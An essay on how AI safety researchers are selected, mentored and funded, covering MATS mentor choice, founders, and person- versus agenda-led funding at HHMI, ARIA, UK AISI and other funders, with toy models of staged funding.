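A mentor gives a junior researcher both someone to learn from and an agenda to work on, so choosing mentors means judging the person and the agenda. *mats mentor selection* describes how MATS chose mentors for its winter 2024–25 programme. The 87 applicants wanted 223 fellows in total, but MATS expected to admit only 80.

MATS listed about 100 possible advisors, invited 30 and recruited the 12 who were available. The advisors mostly rated mentor applicants in their own fields, and the median applicant had four reviews. For each applicant, an advisor could give an overall mark from 1 to 10, a recommended number of fellows and a level of confidence. MATS generally accepted applicants who averaged 7 or more. It also accepted some who averaged between 5 and 7, to keep the research varied and counter possible bias among the advisors. Advisors therefore chose mentors,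 mentors chose fellows, and fellows often chose their own projects, which MATS calls a "chain of trust".

The overall mark combines the quality of the person with the quality of the agenda. An applicant who is an excellent mentor with a weak agenda and one who is a mediocre mentor with an excellent agenda might both get a 6, so an organisation couldn't tell them apart by the mark alone. But an organisation that believed the agenda claim would want the second, while one that believed the researcher claim might prefer the first, because juniors could learn more from her.

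The results are ambiguous in the same way. MATS accepted 11 of 18 applicants in oversight and control but 7 of 24 in interpretability. The advisors may have thought less of interpretability as an agenda or less of those researchers, or MATS may have wanted to limit any one subject's share of the programme. It also accepted one late applicant because that person was very prominent in the field, which is closer to choosing a person than an agenda. If advisors gave separate marks for research direction and mentoring ability, MATS could later compare each mark with how the fellows did.

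Oliver Habryka, who runs the organisation behind LessWrong, objected that outsiders couldn't judge the process from summary statistics about the advisors, such as how many worked on AI control, and asked MATS to be more specific or, ideally, to name them. MATS replied that it had promised not to identify advisors without their consent, and that anonymity let them be honest without fear of reprisals, as in academic peer review. Habryka answered that anonymous peer review is fairly recent and doesn't have a great record, and suggested letting advisors choose to be named.

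MATS later published ten of the twelve advisors' names, including Ethan Perez and Neel Nanda, and said the other two had asked to remain anonymous. Readers can now see whose taste shaped the programme, but not how any advisor weighed a mentor's ability against the mentor's agenda.

### Matching juniors with mentors

If impact is talent multiplied by agenda quality, an organisation has more impact if it puts its strongest juniors on its best agendas. For example, with two juniors of talent 1 and 2 and two agendas of quality 1 and 3, putting the stronger junior on the better agenda yields a total impact of 2 × 3 + 1 × 1 = 7, while the opposite arrangement yields 2 × 1 + 1 × 3 = 5.

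This advice assumes that the juniors' talent is fixed. If weaker juniors learn much more from a good mentor than stronger ones do, spreading the best mentors' time more evenly could be better. In World B, the number of juniors on each agenda also matters, because moving even an average person to a better agenda greatly raises that person's impact. A limit of two or three fellows per mentor may make sense for teaching, but it would then hold back the best agendas unless someone else could supervise the extra people.

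Hiring also depends on the match between researcher and agenda, because mentors on different agendas look for different skills. According to MATS's *A6 — Per-stream-cluster attribute profiles*, a mathematics score one standard deviation higher roughly tripled the odds that an interpretability mentor would rank an applicant, but made little difference to mentors who study dangerous capabilities or AI control. The best junior candidate for one agenda may therefore be an ordinary candidate for another.

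At MATS, applicants rank the mentors' research groups and mentors rank applicants. This uses information that only the applicant and mentor have, such as whether they enjoyed the interview. MATS's *B2 — Stream–applicant matching* reports that in summer 2026, 37% of the 108 people who accepted an offer joined their first choice and 61% joined one of their top three. Most of them therefore got what they wanted, but they may have wanted the most famous mentor rather than the one who suited them best or had the best agenda.

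### Training for execution or for taste

Suppose a programme can either raise a junior's talent by half a standard deviation or teach her to choose agendas better. If she picks the most promising of four agendas, and training raises the correlation between her judgement and their true quality from 0.1 to 0.3, the gains are:

| Training | World A | World B |
|---|---|---|
| Half a standard deviation more talent | 85% | 28% |
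| Better judgement of agendas | 11% | 29% |

Teaching a researcher to choose agendas well is therefore worth about as much as a large improvement in talent in World B, but much less in World A. The second row applies only to researchers who choose their own agenda, so a junior whose employer assigns her projects will gain little from better judgement of agendas until she is more senior.

Organisations still want people who can execute, but Teichman's interviewees expected demand for junior technical roles to fall within two to five years. They regarded research taste as perhaps the most essential skill and the hardest to cultivate. A programme that trains only for today's vacancies could leave its participants with skills that AI agents soon provide more cheaply. But a junior without those skills may not get a first job. Yams and colleagues also think iterators develop taste largely by running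 many experiments and discussing them with others, so practice in execution may be the most reliable way to develop taste, even if execution loses its value.

It isn't clear how much a short programme can improve technical depth or research taste. In the *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective*, participants rated their improvement at 1.53 points out of 10 for technical depth and 1.35 for research taste, but these were self-assessments. yams and colleagues found it more reliable to admit people who were already "90 percent of the way there" than to train even fast learners from scratch in ten weeks.

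### Whether the field undervalues founders

If supervision is the bottleneck, the most valuable hires may be people who create places for others. Ryan Kidd of MATS argued this in *AI safety undervalues founders* (2025), while acknowledging that he had an obvious conflict of interest and less evidence than he would like. He thinks AI safety drives potential founders away by giving researchers more status and often better pay than people who build organisations. He also suspects that people who worry about catastrophe tend to be cautious, and that caution doesn't usually lead people to start companies.

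Kidd wants the field to grow ten- to a hundredfold in eight years. He estimates that the number of researchers grows by 25% a year, which would make the field only about six times larger in that time. Tenfold growth would require 33% a year, and hundredfold growth 78%. He believes there are already enough promising agendas to employ these people well, and that grant-makers and training programmes can maintain standards by rejecting weak applicants.

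Habryka agreed that more people should start organisations but doubted that selection would stay accurate. People who want a field's money and status learn to look like the applicants it accepts, so every test becomes less informative as more of them apply. In the hiring calculation, a larger pool lets an organisation be more selective but lowers the correlation between its scores and talent. If the correlation fell from 0.5 to 0.3, hiring the top 1% would give a smaller gain in either world than hiring the top 10% did at 0.5.

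The two also disagreed about whether this had already happened at MATS. Kidd said the acceptance rate had fallen from 33% in summer 2022 to 4.3% in summer 2025, and that mentor ratings, job placements and coding scores had consistently risen. Habryka thought the median participant had become worse, and claimed that half of the participants could no longer explain why AI might threaten human survival, which Kidd denied. A falling acceptance rate fits both views, since Habryka's argument predicts more applicants of the wrong kind. A later MATS analysis found mentor ratings roughly flat over four cohorts, which doesn't clearly support either view. Kidd attributed part of the change to a move from theoretical to empirical mentors, so he and Habryka may have been looking for different qualities.

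Another reader objected that it is easy to overestimate a founder's multiplier, because people recruited to a hard problem tend to drift to an easier but useless one. This matters more if the agenda claim is true, because a founder who brings twenty people to an excellent agenda could then achieve far more than any one of them, but one who brings them to a useless agenda achieves nothing and takes them away from other work. Habryka similarly wanted founders who had shown, usually by writing in public, that they understood the field's central problems, since safety organisations have no customers to tell them when they are wrong.

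By August 2026 MATS had added a track for founders and field-builders, and it reported that 10% of its 631 alumni had co-founded AI safety start-ups that were still active. The figure doesn't show how much those start-ups have reduced risk.

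## What each claim implies for funding

A funder usually can't supervise researchers or move them to other work, as an employer can, so it has to decide in advance what to fund. It can pay a person for several years and let her choose what to work on, or it can choose an agenda and pay people to work on it.

### What each strategy depends on

Funding a person makes sense if researchers differ greatly in talent, the funder can tell who is better, and the people it picks will choose agendas at least as well as the funder would. Funding an agenda makes sense if agendas differ greatly in quality, the funder can tell which are better, and enough competent people are willing to join. The agenda must also stay productive when people who didn't start it work on it, because most of the money will go to them.

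A funder's best strategy depends on what she can judge, as well as on which claim is true. If agendas matter most but she can't tell good ones from bad, she may do better to fund researchers who can. Even if researchers matter most, picking a promising problem may be the best she can do when she knows none of her applicants and each has written only one paper.

Researchers who are free to choose their work can also leave an agenda that isn't working. Suppose each agenda has a 50% chance of being a dead end, and a researcher finds out after working on it for a year. Over a five-year grant, she can expect 2.5 productive years if she must stay on one agenda, and about 4 if she can switch each time she hits a dead end. Even if her first switch permanently cut her output by 30%, because she was leaving a subject she knew well, she could expect the equivalent of about 3.6.

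This gain comes from researchers being free to change agendas, so it would exist even if they were all equally talented. But it depends on a researcher admitting that her agenda has failed, which is harder if she has built her reputation on it.

### The Howard Hughes investigators

The best-known evidence on funding people comes from biomedical research. In the 1990s the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, an American charity, appointed scientists for five years at a time, let them change direction and tolerated early failure. A standard grant from the US National Institutes of Health pays for a particular project and is hard to renew if that project fails.

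In *Incentives and Creativity* (2011), Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso compared 73 scientists whom HHMI appointed in the mid-1990s with NIH-funded scientists who had won prestigious early-career prizes. They weighted the prizewinners to resemble the HHMI group before its appointment, then looked at how each group's output changed afterwards.

The team estimated that an HHMI appointment raised a scientist's output by 39% and the number of their papers among the most cited 1% by 96%. HHMI investigators also had more failures, publishing 35% more papers that were cited less than their own least-cited paper from before the appointment, after adjusting for the papers' ages.

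Azoulay and colleagues interpret the additional failures as a sign that the investigators took bigger risks, but the investigators' move into newer subjects after their appointment is better evidence of that. Total output rose about as fast as failures, so the share of papers that failed barely changed, while the share that became major successes rose by about 40%.

HHMI gave its investigators freedom, time, patience, generous funding and prestige, and the study can't separate their effects. If HHMI had chosen the agendas itself and given equally long and forgiving grants to the people it recruited, the results might have been just as good. HHMI's selectors may also have recognised scientists who were about to do well, using signs that don't appear in publication records.

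The study compares two ways of funding scientists with similar records, so it does not measure how much scientists differ in talent either. It is evidence that a funder can get more from proven researchers by giving them long, forgiving grants. Most people entering AI safety haven't yet proved themselves, so it is less clear that the same kind of grant would work for them.

### Programmes that start from an agenda

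Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public body that funds ambitious research, put £59m into a single agenda. David Dalrymple, known as davidad, wanted powerful AI systems to act only through a "gatekeeper" that would allow actions that came with a mathematical guarantee of safety. ARIA made him a programme director, and he recruited teams to work on the parts of his plan. ARIA therefore chose a person first, and he then used its money to fund his agenda.

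His plan included £18m for one non-profit organisation to develop the machine learning. In ARIA's interview with him, *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple says ordinary AI models had improved faster than he expected, so he thought many of the abilities he had planned to pay for would soon arrive anyway. Shortly before applications closed, he told colleagues he would probably select nobody. One of them asked why they didn't stop immediately, and they ended the selection process.

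According to ARIA's programme page, *Safeguarded AI*, Dalrymple has since become an adviser and Nora Ammann has taken over as director. Ammann had helped run the programme since before it began, so the handover doesn't show whether someone new to the agenda could continue it. In her May 2026 statement of the programme's goals, also titled *Safeguarded AI*, she moves the £18m to open-source tools that let AI agents write software and prove it correct. She thinks early international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely, and now aims to make society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity. The programme is due to end in late 2027.

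Most of the mathematics is unchanged, but the reason to expect it to reduce risk is different. The original plan was to restrain dangerous AI systems, while the new one is to make other systems harder for anyone to attack. Someone who funded the agenda to restrain dangerous AI might not have chosen it as a way to protect other systems.

Open Philanthropy, a large American foundation now called Coefficient Giving, spread its money more widely. In early 2025, its *A Call for AI Safety Research* invited proposals on a list of research areas the foundation had drawn up with technical advisers. The foundation set aside roughly $40m over five months for grants ranging from credits for running AI models to the first funding for a new organisation. It had given only about $12m to technical alignment and oversight projects the year before, according to Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment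 project*.

Coefficient Giving encouraged people who had barely thought about these subjects to apply, because it had seen many researchers switch into safety and do impactful work. This reasoning is close to the agenda claim, since it depends on good problems making competent newcomers productive. Applications closed in April 2025, and the foundation does not appear to have published an evaluation of what the grants achieved.

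The Alignment Project, run by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), sets problems but leaves the approach to applicants. The two challenges in UK AISI's *Our priority research areas* are to prevent AI systems from doing dangerous things even if they try, and to design systems that don't try. According to UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, the project received more than 800 proposals from 42 countries. Staff judged each proposal on relevance, feasibility, originality, practical use and the team's ability. They shortlisted 101, helped those applicants improve their plans, and funded 60 after expert review.

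The 60 projects differ widely. Yoshua Bengio's non-profit LawZero is building a "Scientist AI", in which one component proposes hypotheses and another checks them. Economists at Yale and MIT are studying how rules and incentives could control AI systems, including systems that deliberately forget. A group at Stanford is trying to make the results of training runs easier to predict.

UK AISI's *The Alignment Project* puts total funding at over £27m, in grants of £50,000 to £1m, with an average of around £450,000. In February 2026 the institute promised another round that summer, but it now says it is unlikely to run a similar programme in 2026. It has published the list of projects but no results, which is unsurprising so soon after the awards. It could learn more than most funders by following the 41 shortlisted applicants it turned down, because it has already scored their proposals in detail.

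### Programmes that start from a person

Person-led programmes in AI safety tend to be smaller, and few let people choose their subject without restriction. FAR.AI, a research organisation, has a $12m grant from Open Philanthropy to pass on to other researchers. According to FAR.AI's *Grantmaking*, the organisation considers only academics and independent researchers whom trusted experts have nominated, because it can't evaluate many applications.

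Nominations save work, but they favour people whom the experts already know. FAR.AI also attaches its grants to projects. One grant pays Nicholas Tomlin of Berkeley to find ways to explain the decisions of superhuman chess and Go systems. The experts choose who is considered, but recipients don't get the freedom HHMI gives to drop a project for something better. FAR.AI has said that it plans open calls on particular research areas, which would make it more like the agenda-led funders.

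The Long-Term Future Fund, a grant-maker that grew out of effective altruism, has supported many individuals directly, including researchers with no employer. Applicants describe what they intend to do, so the fund too judges the plan as well as the person. The MATS Residency is closer to funding based only on the person, since it leaves experienced researchers largely independent, but it is too new to have any results.

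Neither group of programmes has published a comparison that shows whether its strategy works better. The field also lacks a counterpart to the HHMI study, partly because very few safety researchers have had five years of funding with no restrictions on topic.

### Funding many agendas before scaling up the best

A funder who can't tell beforehand which agendas are good can fund several and see which do well. This works best when agendas vary widely in quality, nobody can predict which are good, and the differences show early.

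Suppose a funder has £30m and ten agendas to choose from, all of which look the same at the start. Each £1m removes 20 units of risk if spent on the best agenda, 5 if spent on either of two others, and 1 if spent on any of the remaining seven.

| What the funder does | Units of risk removed |
|---|---|
| Gives everything to one agenda at random | 111 on average, but only 30 in seven cases out of ten |
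| Gives £3m to each agenda | 111 |
| Gives £1m to each, then £20m to the best | 437 |
| Does the same, but early results identify the best agenda only 40% of the time | 220 on average |
| Knows the best agenda beforehand and gives it everything | 600 |

The £10m trial itself removes 37 units of risk, and the remaining £20m then removes another 400. The trial would gain nothing if all ten agendas were equally good, because every row of the table would be the same. It would only delay the funder if she could recognise the best agenda in advance.

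The gain also shrinks if the best agenda runs out of useful work. If it could absorb only another £5m, and the other £15m went to the two second-best agendas, the total would be 212, still nearly twice the total from equal shares.

Spreading money across agendas helps less when they share an assumption. If ten agendas each have an independent 10% chance of working, there is a 65% chance that at least one will. If all ten depend on the same assumption, which has a 10% chance of being true, the chance that any of them works is at most 10%. OpenAI gave a similar reason for contributing $7.5m to the Alignment Project. Business Today's *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund* quotes the company as wanting research that would matter "even if today's dominant methods turn out not to scale".

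A funder also has to decide what to scale up. If one team on one agenda does well, she could give that team more money or pay other people to join its agenda. The first is better if the team's talent produced the result, and the second if the agenda did. She can't learn which from a trial with one team per agenda. Funding two unrelated teams on each of five agendas would give her some evidence, but the same money could fund one team on each of ten agendas.

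The Alignment Project has completed something like the first stage. Its funders say they may consider larger projects in future, but they haven't published a rule for choosing them. ARIA planned both stages for its machine-learning work. It paid up to five teams to spend three and a half months writing full proposals, and was then supposed to give one of them the £18m. But teams can improve a plan in that time and produce hardly any results, so ARIA would still have been choosing between proposals.

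ARIA came closer to increasing funding based on results in its applications work. It cancelled the second call for proposals there too, but said it was considering extensions for a few existing teams that had made exceptional progress. Those extensions would increase funding for particular teams rather than for research agendas.

### When results come late or mislead

The main objection to this approach is that safety research doesn't produce early results a funder can trust. A method that works on today's models may fail on more capable ones, and by the time anyone knows, it may be too late to fund something else.

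Misleading early results would be worse than none. In the example, if they always made one of the other nine agendas look best, the funder would remove only 75 units of risk on average, compared with 111 from equal shares. This could happen if the useless agendas were the ones with quick experiments and impressive demonstrations.

The funder can still do better by ruling out weak agendas, even if she can't identify the best one. Suppose early results rule out five of the seven weak agendas but can't distinguish between the five agendas that remain. If she divides the remaining £20m equally among those five, she removes 165 units of risk, about 50% more than if she had funded every agenda equally throughout. The history of sparse autoencoders suggests that such negative evidence can arrive fairly quickly, since Google DeepMind's team gave them lower priority about a year and a half after they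 became popular. The team could still be wrong, but it found a reason for doubt without needing a superintelligent system to study.

Some agendas would fail any short trial. MIRI's researchers took two years to get from their written agenda to logical induction. A funder who wanted results after one year would have stopped funding them before they proved the agenda's strongest theorem. Funders could give slow agendas a longer trial or reserve a fixed part of their budget for them. But supporters of a bad agenda can always ask for more time, so funders would need to agree at the start on what would count as failure, and when.

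Short trials also give researchers a reason to pick agendas that will look good in a year, since they will lose their salaries if their agendas look weak by then. HHMI's patience was meant to remove this pressure. A funder could combine the two approaches by guaranteeing people's salaries for several years and reviewing their agendas more often. A researcher whose agenda failed would lose her project but keep her income, so she could be the first to admit the failure. This would cost more per person, so the funder could fund fewer agendas.

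Staged funding can help even when the research has produced no results. ARIA cancelled its £18m award because of what other people's AI models could do, not because of anything its applicants had found. If ARIA had handed over the whole sum at the start, it could not have moved the money to tools when its forecast proved wrong.

A funder can also choose problems on which failure shows quickly. Dalrymple gave faster feedback as one reason for ARIA's move towards software and cybersecurity. ARIA now takes proposals on a rolling basis from teams that will build software with machine-checked proofs of its security. The teams will work in eight-week cycles while a separate partner tries to break into what they have built. After a few cycles, ARIA should have a fair idea of which teams can build secure software, though not of how much that software would help against an AI system that no longer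 follows human instructions.
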